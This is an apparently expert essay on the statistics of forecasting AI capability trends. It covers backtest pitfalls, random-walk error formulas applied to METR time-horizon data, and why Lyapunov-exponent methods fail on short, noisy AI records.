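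To keep later revisions out of a backtest, a researcher can fit each forecast to the data as published at its origin date and decide in advance which version of the outcome to score it against. This is possible for METR's series because METR keeps both versions of its estimates public. For the ECI, a researcher could refit the whole index at every origin date, using only the benchmark results published by then. Where no old version of the data survives, the next best option is to alter the early values at random by the size of a typical revision and check whether the backtest result changes.

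### Curves chosen after the outcome

Researchers who leave the later data out of the fit still know what happened, so if the series bent, they will be inclined to test a curve that bends.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data for 15 leading models. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve. The S-curve put the point of fastest growth at June 6, 2025, which would mean that growth had been slowing for months. But they acknowledge that they scored the curve on the data they had fitted it to. Their fit also minimised squared error, the measure they reported, whereas METR's minimised errors on a logarithmic scale.

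The S-curve implied a ceiling of roughly four hours. It put the fastest growth in mid-2025, when METR's estimates for the leading models were around two hours, and a curve of this kind is at half its ceiling when growth is fastest. By early March 2026, a month after the paper, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ge and colleagues meant the curve to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than to serve as a forecast, but S-curves turned out to be fragile too. Their second model, which treats reasoning as a separate technology, put the turning point for reasoning in June 2026.

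The backtest should include the choice of curve, to guard against hindsight. The researcher lists the candidate curves and a rule for choosing among them beforehand, then applies the rule at each forecast origin using only the data available at that time. The measured errors then include those caused by choosing a poor curve. The list should probably be short and the curves simple, since Lafond and colleagues note that fitting more than one parameter to a short series often makes forecasts worse.

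### Indicators that survived

A backtest also depends on which benchmarks and models were chosen before any fitting. Benchmarks go out of use when models saturate them, and researchers may also lose interest in those on which no model makes progress. Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated. These criteria are sensible for measuring current models, but they may leave out tests on which a past forecast of steady progress would have failed. *General capability*, a forum essay, argues more broadly that benchmarks depend substantially on the models they measure. Another forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, says METR adds models when it thinks they are likely to advance the frontier.

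Backtest results also depend on what developers work on. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that companies had explicitly targeted those areas. A backtest on such measures is therefore weak evidence of how well the same method would forecast abilities that are harder to check automatically.

Farmer and Lafond disclosed a selection of this kind. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power and crude oil. They based this choice on each technology's whole record, which a forecaster in the past could not have done, but they report that their basic results were not sensitive to which data they included. For AI series, the best protection is to include every benchmark in use at the forecast origin and keep following each one, even if it stalls.

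Famous trends need a stricter test, because the data that made them famous cannot also be used to test them. ErnestScribbler quotes a description of METR's chart as "the most important chart in the world", and people probably would not have called it that if the trend had failed in its first year. If 100 people each publish a trend line with a one-in-ten chance of holding for three years by luck, about ten will hold, and people will remember those. For METR's trend, only results from after its publication in March 2025 should count.

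Publishing a forecast in advance avoids most of these problems. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviews a forecast made on January 14, 2026, of the longest METR time horizon at the end of that year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came seven weeks later, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, close to the original median, but on a new and harder set of tasks. Whether the forecast did well depends partly on which tasks count, so a forecaster should also specify which version of the indicator will be used to score the forecast.

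### Lead times beyond the record

A backtest cannot test a lead time longer than the record. METR's series starts with GPT-2 in February 2019, so it is less than eight years long. Setting aside three years for the first fit leaves less than five years, which is too short to test a forecast five years ahead.

A backtest also cannot cover conditions that have not yet occurred. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so no backtest that ended before then could have measured how accurate a trend forecast would be after that change. The training-compute record since 2020 covers only years of rapid growth, so a backtest on it cannot measure how large the errors would be if companies cut their spending on training.

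The usual remedy for a short record is to pool many similar series. Many of Farmer and Lafond's series had only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few to learn much from individually, but together they gave 6,391 forecasts at lead times of up to 20 years. Some of the series changed trend, so the pooled errors include those caused by such changes. For anyone forecasting a new indicator, these pooled errors are much better evidence than the indicator's own few years of data.

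Pooling assumes that the series follow the same kind of random process. Farmer and Lafond let each technology have its own average rate of change and its own volatility, then divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that errors for products as different as milk and transistors could go into one sample. The pooled errors show how wrong a trend forecast tends to be for a series of known volatility, but not whether a particular technology's costs will rise or fall. Nuclear power and solar panels emerged at about the same time in the 1950s, but by 2013 the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while the cost of nuclear electricity had risen two- or threefold.

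The series also have to be reasonably independent of one another. If the errors of *n* series have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty benchmarks are worth about two. AI benchmarks could well be that closely linked, since a handful of companies produce most of the record scores and one new model can raise dozens of them on the same day. The technology pool is less varied than it looks, too. Nearly three-quarters of the 53 series are chemicals, and the chemical data came from a book published in 1972.

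Finally, the pool's errors apply to a new series only if it resembles the series in the pool. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year. Training compute grows fivefold a year and the METR time horizon about tenfold, so applying the pool's errors to them is an extrapolation.

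## How errors grow when a noisy exponential trend is extended

Most AI series are too short for a backtest at long lead times, so forecasters need a formula to estimate how wrong a three-year extrapolation might be. The right formula depends on how an indicator behaves after it departs from its trend.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

On a logarithmic chart, a noisy exponential trend appears as points scattered around a straight line. Two quite different processes can produce that picture. Let *y*ₙ be the natural logarithm of the indicator in year *n*, and let μ be its average yearly growth on that scale. In a trend-stationary model, the line is fixed:

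*y*ₙ = *a* + μ*n* + random departure.

Each year's departure has no effect on later years. In a random walk with drift, there is no line to return to:

*y*ₙ = *y*ₙ₋₁ + μ + random shock.

Each shock becomes part of the starting point for the next year and stays there.

Suppose an indicator doubles every year, and the trend line puts it at 70 this year but the actual value is 100. The forecast for next year is 140 if the departure from the line fades and 200 if it lasts. AI series presumably contain both kinds of departure. Measurement error fades because a lucky test run for one model has no effect on the next model's score, while the gain from a better training method lasts because later models also use it.

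Even if a forecaster knows the growth rate exactly, how the forecast error grows depends on whether the indicator varies around a fixed line or follows a random walk. With a fixed line, the error is the target year's departure from the line, which is as large on average ten years ahead as one year ahead. In a random walk, the error is the sum of all the yearly shocks between now and then. If the shocks are independent and each has variance *K*², where *K* is the yearly volatility, their sum over *L* years has variance *LK*², so the typical error grows with the square root of the lead time. A *K* of 0.3 means that growth in a typical year differs from its average by a factor of about 1.35.

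It is seldom possible to tell from the data which model is right. *Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a textbook chapter, fits both to yearly visitor numbers for Australia. Both give growth of 0.17 million people a year, but the stochastic model, a random walk, has much wider forecast intervals. According to *Do Stationarity Transformations Actually Improve Time Series Forecasts?* (2026), choosing the wrong model makes forecasts less accurate, but when shocks fade slowly, it is hard to tell from a short record which choice is wrong.

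Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, calculated how much each mistake increases forecast error. If the trend line is fixed and the growth rate is known, a random-walk forecast has twice the squared error of the trend-line forecast at every lead time, because it starts from a value that contains noise. If the series is a random walk, fitting a line to 200 past values makes the squared error about 28 times as large as a random-walk forecast's one step ahead, but only about 1.2 times as large at very long lead times.

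The effect on the stated uncertainty is worse. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks of 100 periods with average growth of 2.5% and shocks of 5%, then fitted a line to each. The usual formula gave the estimated growth rate a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates actually varied by 0.51 points, about twelve times as much. METR's trend is also a fitted line, so if departures from it persist, an interval that treats them as temporary noise will be far too narrow.

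A random walk can also overstate the uncertainty of a forecast. Clements and Hendry found that, for UK national income from 1870 to 1993, the random walk's intervals were generally too wide and the fixed line's were too narrow. No model gave the best forecasts at all lead times. For technology costs, Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk because it forecast better on average, especially at short lead times.

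### The error formula

The forecaster has to estimate the growth rate, which Farmer and Lafond do by averaging the last *m* yearly changes. The values in between cancel out, so the estimate is the difference between the latest value and the value *m* years earlier, divided by *m*.

The forecast adds *L* years of estimated growth to the latest value. The outcome adds *L* years of true growth plus *L* new shocks. Subtracting one from the other gives

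error = *L* × (true growth − estimated growth) + sum of *L* new shocks.

The new shocks have a total variance of *LK*². The estimated growth rate is an average of *m* changes, each with variance *K*², so its own variance is *K*²/*m*. Multiplying it by *L* multiplies the variance by *L*², which makes *K*²*L*²/*m*. The growth estimate depends only on past shocks, which are independent of the new ones, so the two variances add up:

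error variance = *K*² (*L* + *L*²/*m*).

The *L* term would remain even with an infinitely long record. The *L*²/*m* term comes from misestimating the growth rate, and it grows faster because the resulting error accumulates every year. The two terms are equal when *L* = *m*, so when a forecast extends as many years ahead as the data cover, half of its squared error comes from the estimated growth rate.

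The table shows the size of a typical error (one standard deviation) when *K* is 0.3 and *m* is 6.

| Lead time | Fixed line, growth known | Random walk, growth known | Random walk, growth estimated | Share of squared error from the growth estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | factor of 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 14% |
| 3 years | 1.35 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| 6 years | 1.35 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 50% |
| 10 years | 1.35 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 63% |

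Measuring more often does not reduce these errors. Six years of quarterly data contain 24 changes instead of six, but the growth estimate still depends only on the first and last values. Working out the formula in quarters gives the same error because the factors of four cancel. Quarterly data do improve the estimate of *K*, but only a longer record improves the estimate of growth.

*K* is an estimate, and a poor one when it is based on only six changes. It will sometimes be much too small by chance, which makes an ordinary error look very large relative to it. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, which assigns a higher probability to large errors than a normal distribution does. Relative to the estimated *K*², the expected squared error rises by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 2 for *m* = 5 and 1.07 for *m* = 33.

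### Shocks that come in runs

The formula assumes that one year's shock carries no information about the next. In cost data, a year of unusually fast improvement tends to precede another one. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each yearly change contain a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. Shocks that repeat themselves add up faster than independent ones, and the error variance becomes

*K*² [(1 + θ² + 2θ(*m* − 1)/*m*)(*L* + *L*²/*m*) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²).

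With θ = 0, this is the earlier formula. With θ = 0.63 and *m* = 6, it is approximately

*K*² [1.75 (*L* + *L*²/*m*) − 0.9].

The correction hardly changes the error one year ahead but raises the squared error at long lead times by about three-quarters. This approximation works well for records of more than about 15 changes and less well for shorter ones, so Farmer and Lafond tested their short-window forecasts by simulation.

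Some of the correlation may arise because many of the yearly cost figures are averages over the year, and averaging a pure random walk makes its successive changes correlated. AI records are values on particular dates, so they lack this source of correlation, and the right θ for them could be lower.

### The backtest on 53 technologies

Across the 6,391 forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's backtest, the squared errors grew with lead time *L* roughly in proportion to *L* + *L*²/*m*, as predicted, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. With θ set to 0.63, the simulated errors matched the real ones at almost every lead time but were slightly too small one and two years ahead. The errors also followed the *t* distribution.

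The value of 0.63 for θ is the least convincing part. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from the individual series and averaged the results, they got only 0.25, and their test of the error distribution rejected that value. They doubt that one value suits every technology, but their series are too short to estimate θ separately for each. The higher figure may compensate for something else the model leaves out, such as lasting changes in growth rates. If so, it would be a useful allowance for error in a pool of cost series, but a doubtful guide to the persistence of shocks in an AI series.

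At long lead times, costs fell slightly less than forecast. This optimistic bias was statistically detectable only beyond 11 years. It would probably have been larger if the sample had included the 13 technologies without a clear improvement. Choosing an AI indicator because it has been rising quickly may bias its forecasts in the same way.

Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast the price of solar modules from 33 yearly changes, with an average fall of about 10% a year and a *K* of 0.15. They gave a probability of about 5% that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Even with this long record of a fairly steady technology, their formula gives a 95% range for 2030, 17 years ahead, from about one-eighth of the central forecast to about eight times it.

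### From the formula to a forecast horizon

The formula gives a forecast horizon once the user sets a tolerance. Suppose the outcome must fall within a factor of 3 of the forecast with 80% probability, and the forecaster has data on six yearly changes.

The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.099. For a *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, 80% of outcomes lie within 1.476 standard units of the centre. The horizon is therefore the lead time at which

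1.476 × *K* × √(*L* + *L*²/6) = 1.099.

With *K* = 0.5, the expression under the root must equal 2.22, which gives a lead time of 1.7 years. The table compares this lead time with those under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Horizon if *K* = 0.5 | Horizon if *K* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and volatility known exactly | 2.9 years | 8.2 years |
| Both estimated from six changes | 1.7 years | 3.8 years |
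| Both estimated, correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |

The last row uses the approximate formula on a record shorter than it suits, so its figures are rough.

Volatility limits the forecast horizon more than any other factor. When *K* is 0.5, even a forecaster who knows the growth rate exactly has a horizon of less than three years. Doubling the record from six annual changes to twelve extends the estimated horizon only from 1.7 years to 2.2, assuming the growth rate was constant for all twelve years. Using 24 quarterly changes from the original six years would extend it from 1.7 years to about 2.1, entirely because the forecaster would know *K* better.

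### Faster technologies are more volatile

Across their 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that *K* rises with the speed of improvement. If *g* is the average yearly improvement in natural logarithms, a straight-line fit gives

*K* = 0.02 + 0.76*g*,

which accounts for 87% of the variation in *K*. The price of milk in the United States improved at 0.02 a year with a volatility of 0.02. For DNA sequencing, the fastest of the group, the figures were 0.84 and 0.83. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this link. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

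There is little evidence on fast-improving technologies, since only five of the 53 had a *g* above 0.12. One of these, transistors, had a *g* of 0.50 but a volatility of only 0.24, well below the fitted line. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve, *K* = 0.51*g*^0.72, which rises less steeply as *g* increases.

An AI indicator that grows fivefold a year has a *g* of 1.61, nearly twice that of DNA sequencing. The straight line implies a *K* of 1.24, and the curve implies 0.71. With six past changes and the same tolerance as before, the forecast horizon is about four months using the line and eleven months using the curve. Both are shorter than the one-year gap between data points. The link between *g* and *K* is a good reason to expect AI series to be volatile, but *K* itself has to be estimated from AI data.

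The error in a predicted date is the error in the value divided by the growth rate, so high volatility does not make dates correspondingly hard to predict when growth is also fast. If the volatility *K* is about 0.76 times the growth rate *g*, the growth rate cancels out, and a forecast three years ahead from six changes has a typical date error of about 1.6 years, however fast the indicator grows. Using the curve instead, the error for an indicator growing fivefold a year would be about 0.9 years. The link between volatility and growth is therefore a bigger problem for predicting an indicator's level in 2029 than for predicting when it will pass a threshold.

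### Does the formula carry over to AI records?

The METR time horizon allows a small test. *AI Doubling Rate* lists METR's original estimates, from 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 8.5 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in March 2025, at about 50 minutes. The records at the end of each March give six yearly changes, which range from no growth to ninefold growth. In natural logs, their average is 1.19, or 3.3-fold a year, and their volatility is 0.82.

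Starting from March 2025, the formula with independent shocks predicts 2.4-fold growth over nine months, with an 80% range from 0.8-fold to 7.4-fold. The actual increase was about sixfold (METR, 2026), which is near the top of that range. One result inside such a wide range is weak evidence for the random walk. The 95% interval that Kwa and colleagues gave for the past doubling time corresponds to growth of only 2.2-fold to 3.1-fold, so it clearly failed as a forecast.

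The choice of model matters even more for distant dates. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the METR time horizon would reach one month of work in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The random walk gives almost the same central date, but its 80% interval runs from late 2027 to late 2034.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends a trend in general capability by three years and converts the result into a METR time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula would give an interval this narrow from six yearly changes only if *K* were about 0.22. That would make the indicator slightly steadier than transistors, even though it grows more than three times as fast. The interval may describe the fitted trend adequately, but it leaves little room for future shocks.

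The formula is also hard to apply to AI records because it requires a value of *K*, which the data barely determine. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in mid-March of successive years. Sampling the record each year at the start of March instead of the end moves both jumps into the following year and raises *K* from 0.82 to 1.03. This shortens the horizon for the factor-of-3 tolerance from about nine months to six. Yearly cost averages depend less on a release date.

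Part of the measured volatility is also temporary noise from measurement error. METR says its error bars have typically been a factor of about 2 in each direction. If these errors were independent between models, they would account for more than a third of the variance in the yearly changes. The true share is smaller because some of the error is common to all models. The formula treats this noise as if it accumulated, so it overstates how quickly forecast errors grow.

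Another problem is that the formula assumes each doubling of the time horizon represents the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A small gain in ability could therefore carry a model across much of that range. The leading models passed through it between 2023 and 2025, so some of the volatility in those years may come from the measuring scale and be a poor guide to the errors to expect at longer METR time horizons.

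The formula also ignores that records can't fall, so the bottom of its nine-month range, 0.8-fold growth, was impossible. A more natural model would treat the timing of new records and the size of each improvement separately. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* does this for 25 categories of speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. The combined model forecast new records better than a baseline of no improvement. Epoch AI had too few records over time to settle whether the same pattern holds for machine-learning benchmarks.

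The strongest reason for caution is the assumption that the unknown growth rate stays constant, which is doubtful given the acceleration Epoch AI found. Farmer and Lafond's correlated-shock version roughly allows for changes in trend, because they fitted it to pooled errors that partly reflect such changes. The formula based on six AI data points doesn't allow for them, so its nine-month horizon is probably too long when the growth rate is changing.

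## Lyapunov exponents and what they can say about AI series

In the random-walk formula, forecasts go wrong because of new shocks and a misjudged growth rate. In chaotic systems, they also go wrong because even a tiny error in the starting values grows until it ruins the forecast. The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast that error grows, and researchers can use it to calculate a forecast horizon without a backtest. This would be very useful for AI series, which are short, but AI records meet almost none of the conditions for estimating the exponent.

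### From exponent to forecast horizon

Suppose two copies of a system start a small distance δ apart. If the distance grows exponentially on average, then after time *t* it is about δe^(λ*t*), where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. (A system with several variables has several exponents, but the largest soon dominates.) If λ is positive, small differences grow, and if it is negative, they die out. The forecast horizon *h* is the time at which the distance reaches the tolerance *T*. Setting δe^(λ*h*) equal to *T* and solving gives

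*h* = (1/λ) ln(*T*/δ).

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time it takes an error to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Petchey and colleagues call the equation a heuristic and note that the horizon depends only weakly on δ and *T*, because they appear inside a logarithm.

The standard example is the logistic map, a toy model of an animal population. If *x* is the population as a share of its maximum, then

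next *x* = *rx*(1 − *x*),

where *r* sets the growth rate. May, in *Necessity and Chance*, defines λ for a rule like this as the average logarithm of its slope, ignoring the sign, over a long run. For *r* = 4 there is a shortcut. If *x* is sin²θ, then the next *x* is sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle and therefore any error in it, so λ = ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

With an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is ln(100)/ln 2, or about 6.6 steps. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting value adds only ln(10)/ln 2, or about 3.3 steps.

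The gap grows less smoothly in an actual run. With starting values of 0.300 and 0.301, it is 0.0044 after two steps, shrinks to 0.0012 after three, and passes 0.1 at the seventh. The exponent is an average, and May notes that some parts of a chaotic series may be more predictable than others.

According to *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025), meaningful predictions are conventionally limited to two or three Lyapunov times. Errors grow about 7-fold to 20-fold in that time, so the convention suits only users who can tolerate errors about that many times the initial error. Predictions can reach further from a far more accurate starting point. *Determining Lyapunov Exponents from a Time Series* (Wolf, Swift and colleagues, 1985) calculates that in the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, a starting point known to one part in a million allows prediction for about 9 seconds, or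 roughly 14 Lyapunov times.

*Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026) describes the horizon as a limit on how far ahead any method can predict. This is the horizon's main attraction over a backtest, which measures only the methods that someone has tried. But the limit is calculated from an estimate of λ, so any error in that estimate carries over to the limit.

### Estimating the exponent from a record

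A researcher who knows a system's equations can simulate two copies and watch them separate. With only a record of past values, the researcher has to find two moments when the system was in almost the same state and compare what followed.

A single value rarely identifies a system's state. For example, a pendulum at the bottom of its swing may be moving left or right, and an earlier position shows which. The usual solution is delay embedding, which describes each moment by a list of the current value and several earlier ones at equal intervals. Two moments count as similar if their whole lists are similar. Farmer and Sidorowich (1987), in *Predicting Chaotic Time Series*, used such lists to make short-term forecasts of chaotic data, including measurements of fluid flow.

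The method of Wolf and colleagues follows one pair of neighbours at a time:

1. Take the first point and find its nearest neighbour, ignoring any so close that noise could account for the difference.
2. Follow both for a set time and record the logarithm of the factor by which their distance has grown.
3. If they are now too far apart, replace the neighbour with a closer one that lies in nearly the same direction.
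4. Continue to the end of the record and divide the sum of the logarithms by the total time.

Deciding when two points are too far apart takes judgement. ChaosBook's *Lyapunov exponents* (2017), a chapter of an online textbook, calls it "a dark art". Rosenstein's method, from 1993, pairs every point with its nearest neighbour and never replaces that neighbour. It averages the logarithm of the distance over all pairs at each later step and plots the result against time. The slope of the straight part is λ, but choosing which part counts as straight still takes judgement.

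### Telling chaos from noise

A positive exponent does not establish that a system is chaotic. In a noisy record, two stretches that start out alike drift apart because different shocks hit them, and both methods count this as divergence. *Detecting chaos in hurricane intensity* (2021) therefore also uses a test that George Sugihara and Robert May published in 1990.

The test is based on how forecast skill changes with lead time. As May describes it, the forecaster first builds a library of past patterns, each a list of *E* values. To forecast from a new pattern, the forecaster finds the *E* + 1 most similar patterns in the library, looks up what followed each one, and averages the results, giving closer matches more weight. Repeating this many times gives the correlation between forecast and outcome at each lead time. In a chaotic system with few variables, the correlation starts high and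 falls, and the rate of decline gives an estimate of λ. If the irregularity is independent noise, the correlation is about the same at every lead time, because the noise reduces the accuracy of all forecasts equally.

The logistic map with *r* = 4 looks so random that Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann used it in 1948 to generate random numbers. Standard linear tests can't distinguish it from white noise, a series of independent random values, but Sugihara and May's method predicts its next one or two values with a correlation of 0.89.

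The result can depend on how researchers combine the data. In monthly measles cases for the whole of England and Wales from 1948 to 1966, the correlation hardly fell with lead time, which suggested regular cycles plus noise. In the cases for Birmingham alone, the correlation fell with lead time as it would in a chaotic system. May attributes the difference to adding many cities together, which averages out the irregular but predictable movements in each. An AI index that merges dozens of benchmarks could hide such movements in the same way.

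The test is less reliable when successive noise values are related. Tsonis and Elsner (1992), in *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences*, note that skill can then fall with lead time even without chaos, and propose looking at how the error grows. In chaos, small errors grow exponentially, while in a random walk the error grows only with the square root of the lead time.

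The usual way to remove a trend is to take the change from one value to the next, but this can create a false signal. *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise* (Choi, Chanu and Park, 2026) found that the changes in pure white noise look partly predictable, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. Measurement error in an AI series would have the same effect on its growth rates. Choi and colleagues avoid the problem by training a simple neural network to use the value at one step to predict the change between the next two values. The squared correlation between predicted and actual changes was close to 1 for seven simulated chaotic systems and below about 0.1 for six kinds of noise.

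Permutation entropy does without a forecasting model. The researcher ignores the size of the values and counts how often each ordering of, say, three successive values occurs. With *p* as the share of each ordering, the entropy is

−Σ *p* ln *p*.

Permutation entropy is highest when all six orderings of three successive values are equally common, as in white noise. The logistic map with *r* = 4 never produces three falling values in a row, so its entropy is lower. Choi and colleagues warn that methods based on orderings can be unreliable, since they often rely on contrasts between particular kinds of series. The measure is nearly useless for AI records. A series of records never falls, so apart from ties it has only one ordering, and its entropy is zero whether or not anyone can predict the next jump.

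### What AI records lack

Estimating Lyapunov exponents requires long records. In 1992, Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle argued that it takes at least about 10^*D* data points, where *D* is the dimension of the attractor, the set of states to which the system keeps returning. The dimension is roughly the number of independent variables in the system's long-run behaviour. Wolf and colleagues gave a similar estimate of between 10^*D* and 30^*D* points.

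METR's January 2026 series contained 33 models. By Eckmann and Ruelle's rule, that is enough to estimate a Lyapunov exponent only if the dimension *D* is below about 1.5. A few very simple systems meet this condition, such as the Hénon map, a textbook example with two variables. Wolf and colleagues estimated its exponent to within 5% using 128 points. But chaos in continuous time needs at least three variables. The Lorenz attractor, with a dimension of 2.07, needs at least 117 points by the same rule, and Wolf and colleagues used 8,192.

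AI progress depends on chips, spending, algorithms, staff and release decisions, among other things. If those five varied independently, the rule would require 100,000 points, or more than 8,000 years of data at one new model a month. Sampling the record daily would not help, because the record stays flat between releases.

The rules also have to stay the same throughout. May compares a system with drifting parameters to a pendulum whose length keeps changing. In AI, both the training methods and the tasks used to measure models have changed over the period the data cover. A more basic problem is that both estimation methods depend on finding earlier moments when the system was in nearly the same state. A growing series never returns to an earlier state, so the nearest neighbour of the latest record is the record before it.

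The noise is also too large. Wolf and colleagues recommend at least 8 bits of precision, enough to distinguish 256 levels, although 5 bits gave reasonable results in their tests. The METR time horizon rose by about 14 doublings between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with error bars of roughly one doubling in each direction. With errors that large, only about seven levels can be distinguished over that range, which is slightly less than 3 bits.

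Noise can bias the estimated exponent in either direction. It can produce a positive estimate where there is no chaos, but when Wolf and colleagues added noise to the Hénon map, which is chaotic, their method underestimated the exponent. They also distinguish measurement error from shocks that alter the system itself. Strictly speaking, Lyapunov exponents are not well defined for a system subject to such shocks, and a better training method is a shock of this kind.

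### How a steady trend produces a false exponent

Suppose someone ignores these conditions and applies the definition to two AI series that both grow exactly fivefold a year, with the second starting 1% higher.

| Year | First series | Second series | Difference | Difference in natural logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 101 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 500 | 505 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 2,525 | 25 | 0.01 |
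| 3 | 12,500 | 12,625 | 125 | 0.01 |

In raw units, the difference grows exponentially at a rate of ln 5, or 1.61 a year. Treating this rate as a Lyapunov exponent gives a Lyapunov time of about seven months. With a tolerance of 100 units, the horizon formula gives a horizon of 2.9 years.

But both series are easy to predict. The second is always 1% higher than the first, which puts it about two days ahead. On a logarithmic scale the lines are parallel, so the exponent is zero and the 1.61 was only the growth rate. Faster growth would give a larger "exponent" and a shorter horizon even if the trend were perfectly regular.

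Such a large discrepancy between scales would not occur in a properly chaotic system. When a system stays within fixed bounds, a smooth change of scale leaves its Lyapunov exponents unchanged. When a series grows without limit, a change of scale can change them. Wolf and colleagues point out that exponential separation on a bounded attractor also requires folding, which brings widely separated paths back together. Exponential growth increases differences without this folding.

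A misjudged growth rate does not produce a positive exponent on the logarithmic scale either, because the resulting error grows linearly rather than exponentially.

Subtracting the trend line from the logarithms removes the false exponent, but the few dozen residuals that remain reflect release jumps and measurement error as well as any underlying dynamics.

A regular pattern can also produce a misleadingly long Lyapunov time. *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* cites an exponent of 0.0000934 for the output of rooftop solar panels, which implies a Lyapunov time of more than 10,000 time units. The survey questions the estimate because the output follows regular cycles of sunlight and is largely not chaotic.

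### Where small differences could really grow

AI progress could still be sensitive to small differences if more capable AI speeds up AI research. To avoid the false exponent, let *y* be capability measured in doublings above today's level, and let *f*(*y*) be the speed of progress in doublings per year. Under ordinary exponential growth, *f* is constant.

Suppose one possible path is ahead of another by a small gap δ. The path ahead moves at speed *f*(*y* + δ), which is approximately *f*(*y*) + *f*′(*y*)δ, where *f*′(*y*) is how much the speed rises for each extra doubling. The path behind moves at speed *f*(*y*), so the gap grows at the local rate *f*′(*y*), which takes the place of λ.

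The table compares three invented cases, each starting at two doublings a year. In the last, progress becomes infinitely fast after five years, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. No real process could do that, so the model would have to fail before then.

| | Constant growth | Slow acceleration | Finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed *f*(*y*), doublings a year | 2 | 2 + 0.2*y* | 2(1 + 0.1*y*)² |
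| Local rate *f*′(*y*) today | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Local rate after 4 years | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Growth of a small gap in 2 years | none | 1.5× | 2.8× |
| Growth of a small gap in 4 years | none | 2.2× | 25× |
| Time for a small gap to grow tenfold | never | 11.5 years | 3.4 years |

An exponent measured today would be badly misleading in the singular case. At today's local rate of 0.4, the gap would take 5.8 years to grow tenfold, and the singularity would come before then. Making the starting error ten times smaller would lengthen the horizon by 11.5 years under slow acceleration but by only about 1.1 years in the singular case.

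Predicted dates are much less sensitive to the starting level than predicted values are. In all three cases, the path that starts ahead passes through the same levels as the other, only earlier. If it starts 0.1 doublings ahead, it reaches every later level, including the singularity, about 18 days sooner. The gap in capability grows only because 18 days add more capability when progress is faster.

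The date of the singularity depends much more on the strength of the feedback than on the starting value. If the 0.1 in the singular formula were 0.12, the singularity would come after 4.2 years instead of 5, and if it were 0.08, after 6.3 years. One year of data would do little to settle which value is right. The singular model predicts 2.4 to 2.6 doublings in that year, depending on the feedback strength, and constant growth gives 2.0, so measurement errors of a doubling either way would hide the differences.

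Unsurprisingly, then, the case for this kind of growth rests largely on theory. Epoch AI fitted several curves to its capability measures, including a hyperbolic curve, which has a finite-time singularity. But it linked the acceleration it found to the arrival of reasoning models, and that acceleration could be a single change of pace. In a discussion on *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a forecaster whose model allows for faster-than-exponential growth gave mainly conceptual reasons for including it, rather than citing existing data.

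The feedback could also be weak or negative. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes two opposing effects. AI can contribute to research, but each further advance requires more effort. If the second effect is stronger, *f*′(*y*) is negative, and small differences shrink over time. The paper says that forecasts are especially unreliable when AI systems help improve their successors, but also that progress under current methods may reach its limits by the end of the decade. Those possibilities correspond to opposite signs of *f*′(*y*), and the available AI records are too short and noisy to measure *f*′(*y*) directly.

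### Measuring error growth directly

The useful part of the Lyapunov approach is measuring how fast errors grow. Researchers can do this with a backtest, without assuming chaos. They put the average errors on a logarithmic scale and find how much extra lead time doubles the error.

If errors grow exponentially, this error-doubling time is the same at every lead time. If they grow in proportion to lead time, the error at one year doubles by year two, and the error at two years doubles by year four. In a random walk with known growth, the error at one year doubles only by year four. A steady error-doubling time would therefore suggest feedback, while a lengthening one would suggest shocks or a misjudged growth rate.

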